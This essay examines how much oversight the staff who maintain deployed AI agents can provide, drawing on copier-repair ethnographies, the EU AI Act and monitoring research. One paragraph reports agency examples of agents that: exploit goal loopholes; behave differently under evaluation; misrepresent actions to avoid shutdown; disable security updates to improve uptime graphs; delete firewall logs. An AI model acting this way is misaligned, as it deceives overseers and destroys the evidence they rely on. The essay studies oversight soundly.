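# What oversight maintenance staff can realistically provide for deployed AI

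## Who maintains deployed AI and what oversight asks of them

Maintenance staff here means people whose job is to keep a deployed AI system working, not to design it, test it before release or decide its purpose. Their work is fairly narrow, such as answering alarms at night, resetting accounts, reading complaints and freeing robots stuck on a kerb. Most discussion of human oversight of AI concerns developers, regulators or experts who approve each output. But maintenance staff are near the system all day, and they are often the first who could notice when it goes wrong.

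AI agents have made it harder to say how much oversight maintenance staff can provide. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or email. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other cyber security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK co-wrote, describes agents as systems that take on loosely specified objectives, make long-term plans and run without continuous human intervention, but somebody is still on duty while they run.

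### One shift

An on-call engineer is the engineer on duty to answer alarms from a running system. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, one is on call for the evening at a company whose AI agents handle refunds. An agent reads the customer's email, looks up the order and pays the money back through the billing system. The underlying model belongs to another company. The engineer has graphs of requests per minute, response times, errors and cost, and a phone that rings when one of these crosses a set line. There are also logs of each tool the agents used and when. Complaints come more slowly, through the support desk.

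At 9.40 response times triple. The engineer finds agents queued for the billing system and restarts them, and response times fall again. Engineers call this restoring service, which means making a system usable again, though the cause of the failure may remain unexplained. At eleven the support desk forwards complaints from two customers whose refunds went to the wrong card. No alarm has sounded, the graphs look normal, the payments went through, and the log shows an agent working through its steps in order.

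Another restart probably wouldn't help. The engineer could roll back to an earlier version of the software or of the agents' written instructions, which might help if yesterday's release caused the trouble. Revoking the agents' access to the billing system would stop the wrong payments, but it would also stop the correct ones. The engineer cannot change the model's training, so if the fault lies there, they can only work around it and report it to the company that made the model.

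*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of trouble from that evening. Operational monitoring checks whether the service stays up across its infrastructure, and functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended. The engineer's graphs cover the slow responses well but barely cover the misdirected refunds. The report comes from the US standards agency NIST, which reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. One participant found it "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how"; another did not know what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly. The report lists "Who monitors?" as an open question. These are workshop participants' opinions, and they don't show how often deployed systems go wrong unnoticed.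 Still, the participants included developers and deployers, and it is a little surprising that they had not settled who should do the monitoring.

If the two customers had not complained, the refunds would have been a silent failure, one whose warning sign never reaches a person in a form they can act on. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines such failures using 22 postmortems (written accounts of an incident, its causes and the changes that follow) from a deployed agent service.

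### The upkeep roles

Job titles vary a great deal, but four kinds of work recur.

- On-call engineers answer alarms. They usually have the widest technical powers of anyone awake, and often know little about what a particular customer wanted.
- Administrators of shared tools decide which people, agents and add-ons may connect to an organisation's email, files or code. They can withdraw a permission in seconds. What an agent does with the permission is mostly out of their sight.
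- Support staff read the complaints, so they see consequences, in the words of the people who suffered them. Beyond putting one case right, their main power is escalation: passing a problem to someone with more authority or other expertise.
- Robot attendants walk the floor, or sit at a remote desk, and free, reset or switch off machines that have stopped.

Designers and developers, by contrast, decide what the system is for and how it works. Pre-release testers look for faults before anyone depends on the system, so they are free to break it. Auditors compare records with a standard and usually aren't involved in the daily work. Users want the system's output. These are best treated as roles that one person can move between, since someone in a small firm may write the agent's instructions in the morning and be on call for its alarms at night.

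*AI Maintenance as Care, Respect, and Guardianship*, an essay by Pendergrast and Pendergrast for the AI Now Institute, uses a much wider definition of who maintains AI. It includes low-paid data labellers, the computer scientists who train models, and the officials who decide when to deploy them. That definition suits the essay's purpose, which is to get neglected labour noticed, but it is too wide for judging oversight because it includes people who can retrain the model, a power the engineer on the evening shift lacks.

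Governance research can also overlook maintenance because of how it measures oversight. In *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners about 20 AI systems in active use and graded the human oversight of each by whether a person can affect the final output. By that test, the refund agents count as "autonomous AI" even if an engineer monitors them and can cut off their access.

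### Four acts of oversight

Oversight by maintenance staff consists of noticing that something seems wrong, interpreting it, telling someone who can act, and stopping or correcting the system. A worker can be good at one of these tasks but unable to do another.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of what human oversight requires. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harms less likely and less severe, so a person who monitors the system without affecting the likelihood or severity of harm adds nothing.

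Noticing a problem depends on two of their conditions for monitoring, that the relevant signs are available and that people detect them. Even an attentive person will miss a problem when its signs are hidden, late or scattered across several systems, as on the evening shift, when the graphs were in one place and the complaints in another. When the signs are available, people can still miss them because of a poor display, thin training or fatigue, since people are bad at watching for long stretches when nothing happens. An alarm means the engineer doesn't have to watch, but only for faults that somebody foresaw when setting it.

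Gaube and colleagues' remaining condition for monitoring is that the overseer must interpret the signs, judging how likely and how serious the problem is. They list experience, prior beliefs and the perceived consequences of a mistake among the influences on that judgement. Two misdirected refunds might mean that two customers mistyped a card number, or that four hundred refunds went astray and only two customers have checked their statements.

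Under the framework, reporting a problem to someone who can act is a form of intervention. For maintenance staff it is often the only form available, and it fails in its own ways. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people halt or override individual outputs. In the systemic layer, developers and others study patterns over weeks and then redesign or retrain the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce laws and contracts. An overseer in the real-time layer who finds a risk too big to fix there can flag it to the systemic layer, but the flag is useful only if someone there has the job of reading it. When the researchers applied their template to a hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that each would leave the matter to the other.

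Stopping or correcting the system requires what the framework calls capability and feasibility. Capability covers permission, skill, an accurate understanding of the situation, coordination with others and willingness. Feasibility means that the action is available and worth its consequences at that moment. The engineer at eleven o'clock has the password that would cut the agents off from the billing system and knows how to use it, but may not be willing to, because this would halt every refund in the company on the evidence of two emails. Much depends on whether the engineer also has stop authority, the recognised right to halt a system without first getting permission, which the password alone does not give.

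Maintenance staff do not count as overseers by default under the definition used by Gaube and colleagues. They insist that oversight "does not arise incidentally" and that an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. An engineer who stumbles on a strange payment while looking for a slow server is therefore not performing oversight, and the paper describes technical support as someone the overseer calls. The researchers are strict with good reason, because they worry about an illusion of control, in which people on the spot carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm and then become scapegoats. A company that counted everyone with an alarm phone as an overseer would create that illusion. Whether unassigned staff catch problems anyway is an empirical question that a definition cannot settle. Gaube and colleagues also allow one person to fill several roles, so an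 organisation could openly give its on-call engineers an oversight role, with the time and training to match.

The framework is an argument about what oversight needs, and the paper does not measure whether oversight arranged this way works better. The paper applies its template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, none of which is a service run by AI agents. For systems of many interacting agents, it concedes that real-time oversight may not be feasible.

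### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14* (European Commission page, text as of 27 July 2026), the provider, which is the company that supplies the system, must enable the people assigned to oversight to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Finally, they must be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. All of these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

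The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's own duties, the deployer being the organisation that uses the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls, generally for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk as the Act defines it, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use.

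The two articles cover all four acts. An assigned person must be able to notice, interpret and stop, while the organisation has the duty to tell the outside world. Article 26 does not specify how a concern gets from the support desk to whoever writes to the regulator, or how much authority is "necessary". A deployer could presumably argue that an overseer who must call a manager before pressing the stop button has enough. Maintenance workers who aren't assigned to oversight gain nothing directly from either article.

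None of these duties applies yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's note *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force six days before that date and postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems in service before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Many agents, quite possibly including the refund agents, would fall in neither annex.

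A weaker duty already applies to AI systems of every risk level. Providers and deployers must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate the systems, which clearly includes maintenance staff. The European Union softened this duty in the same regulation, and employers need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

### Why begin with repair work

The main legal duties are still a year or more away, so practice is a better guide than law to what maintenance staff can do. The longest record of practice concerns older machines. Much of it consists of ethnographies, studies in which a researcher spends a long time with a group of people, watches them work, often joins in, and records both what they do and what they say they do. The best known in this field is the anthropologist Julian Orr's account of photocopier technicians.

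Ethnography suits this subject because much maintenance work goes unrecorded. Manuals describe how a repair should go. Incident reports begin only after somebody has decided there was an incident, so they miss the odd noise that a technician heard and either followed up or ignored. A researcher standing beside the technician can record the noise and the technician's response. Pendergrast and Pendergrast argue that maintainers are often the people best placed to judge how a system works and how to improve it, because they know their machines so closely. The claim is attractive, but their essay offers no field evidence for it. Repair ethnographies at least show what that close knowledge consists of, which makes it possible to judge whether people who look after AI agents have anything like it.

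The methods used to repair a copier may well not work for an AI agent. A copier does not pursue a task, and when it jams, nobody has arranged the evidence. A technician can open the cover and can often make the fault happen again. Rao and colleagues note that an agent given the same task twice may do it differently each time. The on-call engineer also typically has no access to the inside of another company's model.

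The evidence is also less trustworthy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may find loopholes in their goals, behave differently under evaluation, or misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down. Some of their examples involve maintenance. An agent meant to maximise uptime might disable security updates because they require reboots, which would make the on-call engineer's graphs look better. In another example, an insider asks an agent that installs patches to clean up the firewall logs as well, and it deletes the record that a person would have used to find out what happened. The agencies made these cases up as illustrations, so they don't show how often such failures occur. But a copier technician's skill might not transfer to cases like these, because it relies on symptoms that neither the machine nor anyone else has altered to look like good health.

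## Field studies of how repair workers notice and diagnose faults

### Orr and the copier technicians

Julian Orr came to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in 1979 to provide technical support for a computer and a colour laser printer the company was developing there. By 1984 he was studying the technicians who repaired Xerox photocopiers in customers' offices. To prepare, he took the company's own training in Virginia, spending three weeks on the 1075, a 70-copy-a-minute machine that was the technicians' main responsibility. Brand writes in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* that this training let Orr blend in as a colleague and follow the technicians' very compressed jargon. Orr then went with them on service calls and listened to how they talked to customers and each other.

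Orr's book about his fieldwork, *Talking about Machines* (2016), first published in 1996, begins with five episodes of work in the field, according to a review titled *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr*. His fieldwork extended beyond these episodes. Orr (2000), in *Lessons from Frankenstein on Technology and Society*, reports fifteen years of studying technicians at one corporation, and Orr and Crowfoot (1992), in *Design by Anecdote*, describe three weeks with four teams in and around Denver. But all of this work was at a single company, which also employed Orr, and according to the review he set out to see work solely from the worker's side. The book is therefore better evidence of how technicians reasoned than of how often they were right.

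Orr thought technicians were looking after a three-way relation between themselves, the customer and the machine, whereas Xerox's official view was that they carried out rote repairs on identical broken machines. Brand reports that about half the problems came from misuse, such as loading paper with the curl facing the wrong way or buying cheap toner. The machines weren't really identical either, because Xerox had designed the 1075 for fewer than 40,000 copies a month and some customers ran six or seven times that many, which soon produced faults nobody had planned for.

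Orr calls users the copier technicians' principal source of information about a machine's troubles, and sometimes the only one. Technicians therefore taught users the vocabulary, so that a user who said "collator" meant the collator and not the document handler at the other end of the machine. They also taught users what to look at, including the state of the originals and where the paper had stopped. Technicians protected their relationships with customers, and worried more about a colleague upsetting a customer in their territory than about a colleague damaging a copier.

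### One diagnosis, from crash to cause

Brand quotes a senior technician describing a case to his colleagues. A 1075 copier at the end of the hall ran for about two cycles, shut down, and displayed the error code E053 when it came back up. The story doesn't include the customer's complaint, but the customer is unlikely to have reported much more than that the copier kept crashing.

Error code E053 indicated a blown circuit breaker, which many different faults could cause. The manual's entry for the code listed components to replace but omitted the dicorotrons, four parts that manage the electrical fields used to form the copy. A technician who followed the entry could spend hours replacing components while the machine kept crashing.

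The code was misleading because Xerox had recently fitted these copiers with an improved circuit board. On the old board, a short in a dicorotron burned the board out, which was expensive but presumably left evidence of the fault. The new board survived because the short tripped a safety interlock in the power supply instead, but the machine then crashed with E053, which made the fault harder to trace.

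The technician and a colleague called Weber worked on the problem for four hours. They eventually found the fault by keeping the copier running until it failed again. The error code E053 occasionally appeared with a second code, F066, which looked spurious because it was usually absent. The manual's entry for F066 led them to the dicorotrons. They checked them all, found one dead and replaced it, and the copier then ran fine.

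The apparent electrical supply fault was therefore a short in the imaging parts, and the only informative code was the one that had looked like noise. In most of the hard diagnoses Orr watched, technicians likewise reinterpreted facts they already had, then ran new checks based on the new interpretation. He thought working in pairs was so popular because a second person brings a second reading of the same facts.

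This account has the usual weakness of success stories told afterwards, which is that it covers four hours of failed attempts in one clause. Orr called such accounts "war stories", and technicians told them partly to build a reputation.

Other cases took longer to diagnose. *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice* (Brown and Duguid, 1991) drew on studies like Orr's to argue that real work usually differs fundamentally from the manual's description of it. *Transforming Capabilities* (Doty, 2003) reprints their account of a copier that crashed readily under test and produced plenty of error codes, but the codes did not match the crashes. The technician called in a specialist, who was equally baffled. Replacing the machine would have been expensive for the company and lost them the customer's trust, so they worked on it from the morning through the afternoon until they had a diagnosis.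 An on-call engineer rarely has a day to diagnose a stopped service.

### What made noticing possible

Orr and Crowfoot explain that each technician was responsible for particular copiers in particular offices and kept returning to the same machines. The technician might telephone a customer afterwards if unsure that a repair had worked. Rural teams had a harder job because one technician might cover 30 to 40 types of machine and see only one or two examples of some of them. *Memories of my days as a Field Engineer*, a 2026 blog post by a former computer technician, shows how quickly repeated repairs can teach someone to diagnose faults. After a couple of weeks of repairing newsroom terminals, the engineer could use the symptom to trace most failures to one of four chips. A single horizontal line across the screen meant the vertical deflection chip had failed. Replacing that chip took under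 five minutes, compared with about 20 minutes for the whole board.

Repetition also taught technicians what was normal, which could be quite different from what the designers intended. Orr suggests that engineers understand a machine through its intended behaviour and its failure statistics, while technicians know what it does in use. One small copier was sold as able to print on card, but after about a month the feeder wore slightly and card began to jam, though ordinary paper still fed well. A technician who knew this would not look for a new fault when card jammed.

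Technicians diagnosed largely by sound and touch, according to the review of Orr's book, and such skills are hard to put in a manual. They also used what people had left behind as evidence. On one call, a technician started with the copies in the waste bin and worked out from them that the machine had a different problem from the one the customer had reported. Users had thrown away the bad copies, so the technician only had to find what those copies had in common.

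Customers gave technicians information that they could not have found by inspecting the machine. Orr describes a copier that suddenly began making very faint copies. The technician could find no cause and finally changed the toner because there was nothing left to try. The copies improved, but the technician was unhappy because neither the problem nor the fix made sense. Then a user mentioned having refilled the toner bottle, which users were supposed to replace, from a bottle meant for another model. That model's electrostatic charges were reversed, so its toner could not work in this copier. Without this chance remark, the copier would still have been fixed, but nobody would have known to stop the user from doing it again.

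Finally, technicians could depart from the manual. Its decision trees listed what to test and what to replace, but didn't explain why. Brand cites one recommendation to replace every circuit board in the machine, which no one would ever have followed. When technicians did use the trees, they tried to work out what each test was for. They trusted the schematics because these showed how the parts were connected, which let them reason from cause to effect.

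This freedom is useful only to someone who understands the machine. *Memories of my days as a Field Engineer* criticizes Orr's book for saying little about poor training and bad documentation. Honeywell, the writer's first employer, supplied manuals that explained the theory behind most of its equipment, and the writer considers them key to diagnosing it well. At a later job, the writer returned from several weeks of training to find that every engineer in the district had tried to fix one customer's tape drive. The drive had started with a simple fault in reading data, and the engineers had added eight or nine more. This is one person's recollection from decades later, told with some pride, but technicians who tell stories to gain a reputation have little reason to tell this one.

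### Repair from a screen, a telephone and a sensor

Several field studies looked at work in which some of these conditions were missing. The best known is Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), which includes fieldwork in American pulp and paper mills during the 1980s, when the mills were moving operators from the plant floor into control rooms. On the floor, operators had judged pulp by its feel and smell, and a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire. In the control rooms, they monitored the same process through numbers on screens. Zuboff called the old ability action-centred skill and the new one intellective skill, the ability to work out from data what is happening out of sight.

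Many operators at first distrusted the numbers and wanted to go and look at the plant. Some became good at reading them and noticed relations between distant parts of the plant that nobody on the floor had been able to see. So people can learn to work without physical cues, at least where managers give them time and let them learn how the process works. But these operators had years on the floor to help them understand the numbers, and could still walk out and check, whereas staff who look after AI agents work from a screen from the start.

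Telephone support staff have no direct contact with the machine they are diagnosing. For *Diagnosing machine problems on the phone*, O'Neill, Castellani and colleagues spent three weeks in a European call centre where staff helped customers fix copiers and printers. The staff had a database of known faults and a technical vocabulary, but the machine was with the customer, who often could not reach it from the telephone and had to walk back and forth with each instruction.

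Callers began by describing a symptom or guessing at the cause, usually incompletely and in everyday words. Staff asked questions, had the caller run tests, and translated the answers into terms that matched entries in the database. They often asked callers to repeat steps the callers said they had already tried, partly because a caller might have done only part of a step. Often staff could find the cause only by trying a fix. For example, if a paper jam stopped after the caller put in a fresh ream, damp paper had probably caused it.

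Above all, the call centre lacked a full service history. Its notes on earlier calls were brief and left out what visiting engineers had done on site, so staff might learn by accident, from a caller's complaint, that an engineer had been there the week before. O'Neill and colleagues did not measure how many faults the staff diagnosed correctly, but they show that diagnosis by telephone depends on someone on site who can inspect and handle the equipment. When that failed, staff could send an engineer. A support worker dealing with a misdirected refund can question the customer in much the same way, but the customer can see only the result, not the AI agent.

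When sensors monitor equipment, the first report of a fault no longer comes from a person. Röhl (2023), in *When to Care*, followed Swiss Federal Railways technicians in 2017 as they maintained signals and switches (the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another). Most faults reached them as automatic tickets. A newer diagnostic system also measured the electric current in each switch and reported an error when the current exceeded a reference value, in order to find a stiff switch before it stuck.

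One morning in Zurich, Röhl and a repair crew set out for the suburb of Thalwil in response to a low-priority ticket from that system, but an urgent fault took them back to the station they had just left. When they reached Thalwil, the error had disappeared. They cleaned and oiled the switch anyway, thinking it couldn't hurt. Back at base, a veteran called Harry told them that someone had maintained the same switch only days before. He suspected that the maintenance itself was disturbing the sensors.

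Harry may have been wrong. Röhl points out that the technicians were arguing from correlation, and only the developer of the diagnostic system could examine how it worked. But to form the suspicion, someone had to remember an earlier job on the same switch and connect it with an alarm that had already gone. Most of Harry's colleagues were satisfied once the system showed that a problem had cleared, but he kept checking for a shared cause behind separate incidents, often after his shift.

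Another of his employer's programs added up the minutes of delay that each disruption caused and assigned them to a department. A total of 250 minutes or more required a written report. Röhl argues that this rewarded quick repairs over long-term diagnosis. An on-call engineer who is judged on how fast the service comes back has a similar incentive to restart the agents without investigating the fault.

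Röhl does not settle whether the sensors were worthwhile. He accepts that they prevented some of the worse consequences of switch failures, but he has no count of false alarms to weigh against that benefit. He thinks the technicians still needed their skill after automation, to judge which alarms to believe.

### Faults nobody counted

We can't tell from these studies how many faults the workers missed, because an ethnographer can record only the faults that either the technician or the ethnographer notices. Orr's training gave him some chance of spotting what a technician had overlooked, but he had no list of the real faults to check against. Measuring a miss rate requires an experiment in which researchers plant known errors.

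The studies also have no comparison group, so they can't show whether other workers would have done as well. Orr's technicians were not a random sample. Many had learned on the Xerox 4000, a notoriously unreliable copier, and Orr thought this had made them resourceful and inclined to pool what they knew. The tape drive with eight extra faults suggests that another district might have looked very different. These studies are good evidence that close contact can make a certain kind of noticing possible, but they don't show that such noticing happens reliably.

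### What changes when the machine is an AI agent

Repeated contact means something different when many copies of an agent run on one model. A technician could compare a faulty copier with a working one, but if the fault is in the model, every copy of the refund agent has it and there is no working copy to compare. On the other hand, anything an engineer learns from one copy may apply to all of them. Copies do differ in their instructions, tools and customers, so staff can still learn what is normal for a particular deployment, such as how many steps an ordinary refund takes and which tools it needs.

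Familiarity with a model goes out of date differently from familiarity with a copier. Copiers wear, and a worn feeder jams on card before it jams on paper. A model, by contrast, behaves as before until its provider replaces it or changes the software that runs it. Months of familiarity may then suddenly be of little use, and the engineer may not know that anything has changed.

Technicians found the dead dicorotron by making the copier fail repeatedly, which is harder to do with a model. One reason is that developers usually build some randomness into a model's choice of words. But answers can vary even without that randomness. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab gave an open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set to always pick the likeliest next word or word fragment.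 They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 fragments, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

The answers differed because the load on the server varied. Servers handle requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service. A different batch size changes the order of some of the arithmetic, which changes the rounding and occasionally changes which word the model produces. The researchers rewrote the arithmetic routines so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers came out identical, though more slowly. An engineer who rents the model from another company cannot make that repair. The problem is worse with an agent, because one different word early on can lead to a different tool and then a different task history.

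*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how three faults in the software and servers that ran Claude models made some answers worse in August and early September of that year. Anthropic had announced nothing because it had not meant to change the models' behaviour. One fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic's own tests did not pick up the decline that users were reporting, and its privacy rules limited how far engineers could look into users' conversations to find examples. These engineers had full access to the model and the servers, which the engineer on the evening shift does not have.

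The copier at the end of the hall crashed every time, but an AI fault may appear in only some runs, so one clean rerun is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If a fault appears in one run out of 50 and the runs are independent, 50 reruns will all look fine about 36% of the time. The engineer would need about 150 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A refund agent that runs again may also pay the customer again, so the engineer needs to run these tests on a safe copy of the billing system.

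An on-call engineer still has some freedom to depart from the manual, and can ignore the written procedure to test the billing connection, the agents' instructions or yesterday's software release. The engineer can't inspect the model itself, much as the Swiss technicians couldn't inspect their diagnostic system. Many copier faults were in the toner, the paper or the user, so engineers may also find many faults without inspecting the model. The copier studies don't show how large that share is for agents.

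Response times, costs and logs of tool use are rough substitutes for physical cues, and Zuboff's study of operators suggests that people can learn to read such data well. It is harder to replace the evidence that technicians found in the waste bin, where office workers threw copies they could see were faint. A fluent wrong answer looks like a fluent right one, so the person who receives it may well keep it and act on it. The agent's own summary of a task can be just as fluent, and an engineer who reads only the summary has no reason to look further.

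Relying on customers to report faults probably carries over to AI best where the customer can check the result. A customer will notice from a bank statement that a refund never arrived, but may never find out that a plausible explanation of the refund policy was wrong. The call centre's habit of turning complaints into fuller descriptions is also worth copying. Support staff can ask for the order number and the exact time so that an engineer can find that run in the log, which matters more when nobody can count on reproducing the fault.

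## Field studies of war stories and of databases built to store them

When a technician worked out why a copier kept crashing, colleagues could use the answer only if they heard about it, because the manual was unlikely to include it. *Semantics of Procedures* (Moran, Russell and colleagues, 1988) analysed the fault-finding procedures for the 1075 copier, in a Xerox project partly funded by the US Army. Each procedure was written for a single fault, and none covered trouble that arose when one part of the machine disturbed another. The researchers, who included Orr, doubted that better writing would solve this, because the people who write procedures can't anticipate every condition under which a complex machine will fail. Technicians made up for the gaps by talking over breakfast and cribbage, and by telling war stories about difficult repairs.

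### What a war story does

Technicians often told war stories in the middle of a diagnosis, when they knew a lot about a machine but still couldn't make sense of the facts. Cox (2007), in *Reproducing Knowledge*, quotes Orr's description of this as "a way of pushing the facts around". They recalled similar machines, and one of the stories might suggest an interpretation nobody had tried. Listeners also knew the teller, so they could judge how far to trust the story, which is harder to do with an error code.

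The technicians later told the same stories to people who had not been there. Brand explains that they usually worked alone, so nobody would learn of a clever repair unless the technician who made it described it. The teller gained a reputation for competence, and the listeners learned about a new fault. A team also shared responsibility for its calls, so its members had little to gain from keeping a good fix secret.

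The senior technician's story about the crashing copier and its E053 code takes under 200 words and follows a quite different order from the repair. The technician first gives the answer (a shorted dicorotron), then the condition (the new circuit board) and the mechanism (the tripped interlock). The technician mentions the second code next, and the copier at the end of the hall and the four hours last.

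Someone who heard this and later met E053 could go straight to the dicorotrons if the machine had the new board, and would know that the story didn't apply if it had an old one. Orr and Crowfoot think this is why stories suit the job. The context shows that the facts came from a real repair and limits their use to situations like the one in which they were true. How useful a story is during a diagnosis therefore depends on how closely the original situation resembles the current one.

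Orr and Crowfoot describe a Xerox service manager in Denver who told a meeting about a furnace technician. The technician had talked to colleagues by portable radio throughout a repair at the manager's home. The people at the meeting thought that furnace repair and copier repair were similar enough, since both meant working alone on a complicated device in somebody else's building. Xerox gave radios to five work groups. After six months, Orr reports, the technicians were sure that the radios helped with diagnosis, parts, morale and the training of newcomers, but the company wanted savings in dollars.

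Xerox's managers were slow to accept that talk was part of the work. According to Cox, one of the company's first reactions to Orr's findings was to put up posters telling people not to waste time on war stories.

### Eureka, a database of tips

Some of Orr's colleagues at the Palo Alto research centre wanted fixes to spread beyond the team that had found them. They had first built an expert system, a program that diagnoses faults by following rules. Technicians who saw it in 1991 called it ingenious but not much use, because it covered only common faults that everyone could already fix. The researchers then decided to let technicians supply the knowledge, in a database called Eureka. Orr, who advised the project, traces the idea to the notes that technicians wrote in their manuals, which broke company rules.

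Each entry in Eureka, called a tip, had three parts headed problem, cause and solution. In one that Brand reprints, a copier jammed on coated paper and displayed a message that the paper was too narrow. The paper was actually too flat, or curled the wrong way, so it went in crooked. The tip's author advised loading it with the curl facing down, "contrary to what we have been taught", and as a last resort coating part of the paper path with antistatic fluid, which would last for 10,000 to 15,000 copies. The fluid is a workaround, an unofficial fix that keeps work going without removing the cause of the problem. The tip ended with the author's name and employee number for anyone with questions.

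Before a tip was posted, the technician who wrote it sent a draft to a local expert, and the two of them improved it. Technicians and engineers then reviewed the tips centrally, rejecting some and removing duplicates. Xerox France offered to pay for tips, but the technicians who helped design the system thought payment would encourage a lot of poor ones, and asked for authors' names on the tips instead.

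Eureka spread from France, where 1,300 technicians had it, to Canada in 1997 and eventually to all 25,000 Xerox technicians. Within a year of the French launch, technicians there were together adding about one approved tip a day, and each consulted the database more than twice a week on average. About 20% had written a tip. A Xerox estimate in KMWorld's *Xerox from internal solution to KM product* put the worldwide share at 25%.

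A low share of writers isn't necessarily a failure. The French figures show several hundred consultations for every new tip, so a few good authors could help a great many colleagues. It matters more which knowledge nobody wrote down, and Orr's fieldwork in Montreal and Vancouver is more informative about that than the totals. Almost every technician Orr met said Eureka had been useful, but Orr saw fairly little use of it, because most calls were routine and people with a hard problem asked a teammate first if they could.

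Orr compares two technicians. One had 21 years' experience and had previously worked as an adviser to other technicians. After solving a case in which the copier was misreading the document on the glass, this technician was delighted and sent in a tip that evening. The other had only a few years' experience and described two recent problems to Orr with great enthusiasm. When Orr asked about writing them up, the enthusiasm vanished: "I suppose I should, because, what is it? Fifty dollars or something?" Someone had apparently revived the idea of paying for tips, but it wasn't motivating this technician much.

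Orr sees writing a tip as a different task from telling a story. A storyteller can explain further when a listener looks puzzled, but a tip writer has to guess what an unknown reader already knows. A tip also has to supply the context that a note in the margin of a manual gets from the page it is on. After ten years on a product, many technicians found their own practice unremarkable and couldn't tell which parts would be new to others. Orr admits not knowing why so few wrote tips.

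### What Eureka saved

The best evidence that Eureka worked comes from an early trial in France. The developers trained 40 technicians to use it and compared them with 40 similar technicians who did not have it. After two months, the Eureka group had about 10% lower parts costs and about 10% shorter service times. Return visits and the other standard measures did not differ significantly, so there was no sign that the group was saving time by doing worse repairs. Few studies of this kind of knowledge have a comparison group. But the trial was short, and the developers matched the technicians instead of assigning them at random, so the Eureka group may already have been more motivated.

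The larger claims are harder to check. Brand reports savings of 5% to 8% on product maintenance in Canada, and cites Cindy Gordon, who had overseen the project there, for a roughly tenfold return on investment. Xerox expected technicians to write and check tips without pay and on top of their normal workload, which presumably raised the return.

KMWorld's *Eureka! Xerox discovers way to grow community knowledge* describes technicians in São Paulo who were about to replace a $40,000 colour copier when they found a Canadian tip in the Eureka database suggesting a new 90-cent connector. The connector fixed the machine, and the tip went back to the factory so that Xerox could remove the problem at its source. This is a war story about the database and probably not a typical case. Eureka's developers said that Xerox had no formal process for adding what technicians had learned to its manuals.

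### How the Xerox case changed in the retelling

Cox compared the published accounts of the Xerox technicians, mainly Orr's book and a case study that Biren wrote in 2000 for the business school INSEAD. The phrase "war story" means different things in the two. In Orr's book, it is a story that several people improvise face to face, and it may be as much about handling the customer as about the machine. In the case study, it is a database entry about a technical fix, with one owner and a formal check.

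The case study also portrays managers more favourably than Eureka's developers do. The developers say they worked in France partly because it was far from a head office that opposed them. Biren introduces Eureka after a long passage on how early Xerox had taken up "knowledge management", which would lead most readers to assume that senior managers were behind it. Cox suggests that the account changed partly because Xerox was selling the software, and because a public relations firm it hired in 1996 had advised it to use its research centre to repair its image.

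This critique does not overturn the French trial's findings. Cox acknowledges working only from published documents and does not deny that Eureka saved money. But Cox shows that Eureka stored only part of what the technicians knew, namely fixes that would work on any machine of the same type. Only the local team knew the history of a particular copier and the habits of the office that used it. The technician with the misleading document told Orr that they would never have understood the fault without meeting the user and seeing the originals.

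Orr worried that a database would let managers forget that technicians still had to talk to each other. A company that files a report after every AI incident could make the same mistake, for instance by deciding that its on-call engineers no longer need time together at shift changes.

### Postmortems, public databases and talk

The closest written equivalent to a war story for AI systems is the postmortem, such as Anthropic's account of the three faults in its Claude service. But companies usually keep postmortems private, so outsiders rely on public databases.

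Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe two of the best-known databases of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents when they wrote. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors check them and group them into incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to an incident. The monitor collects news articles automatically and uses language models to sort them. It may count articles about the same event as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart.

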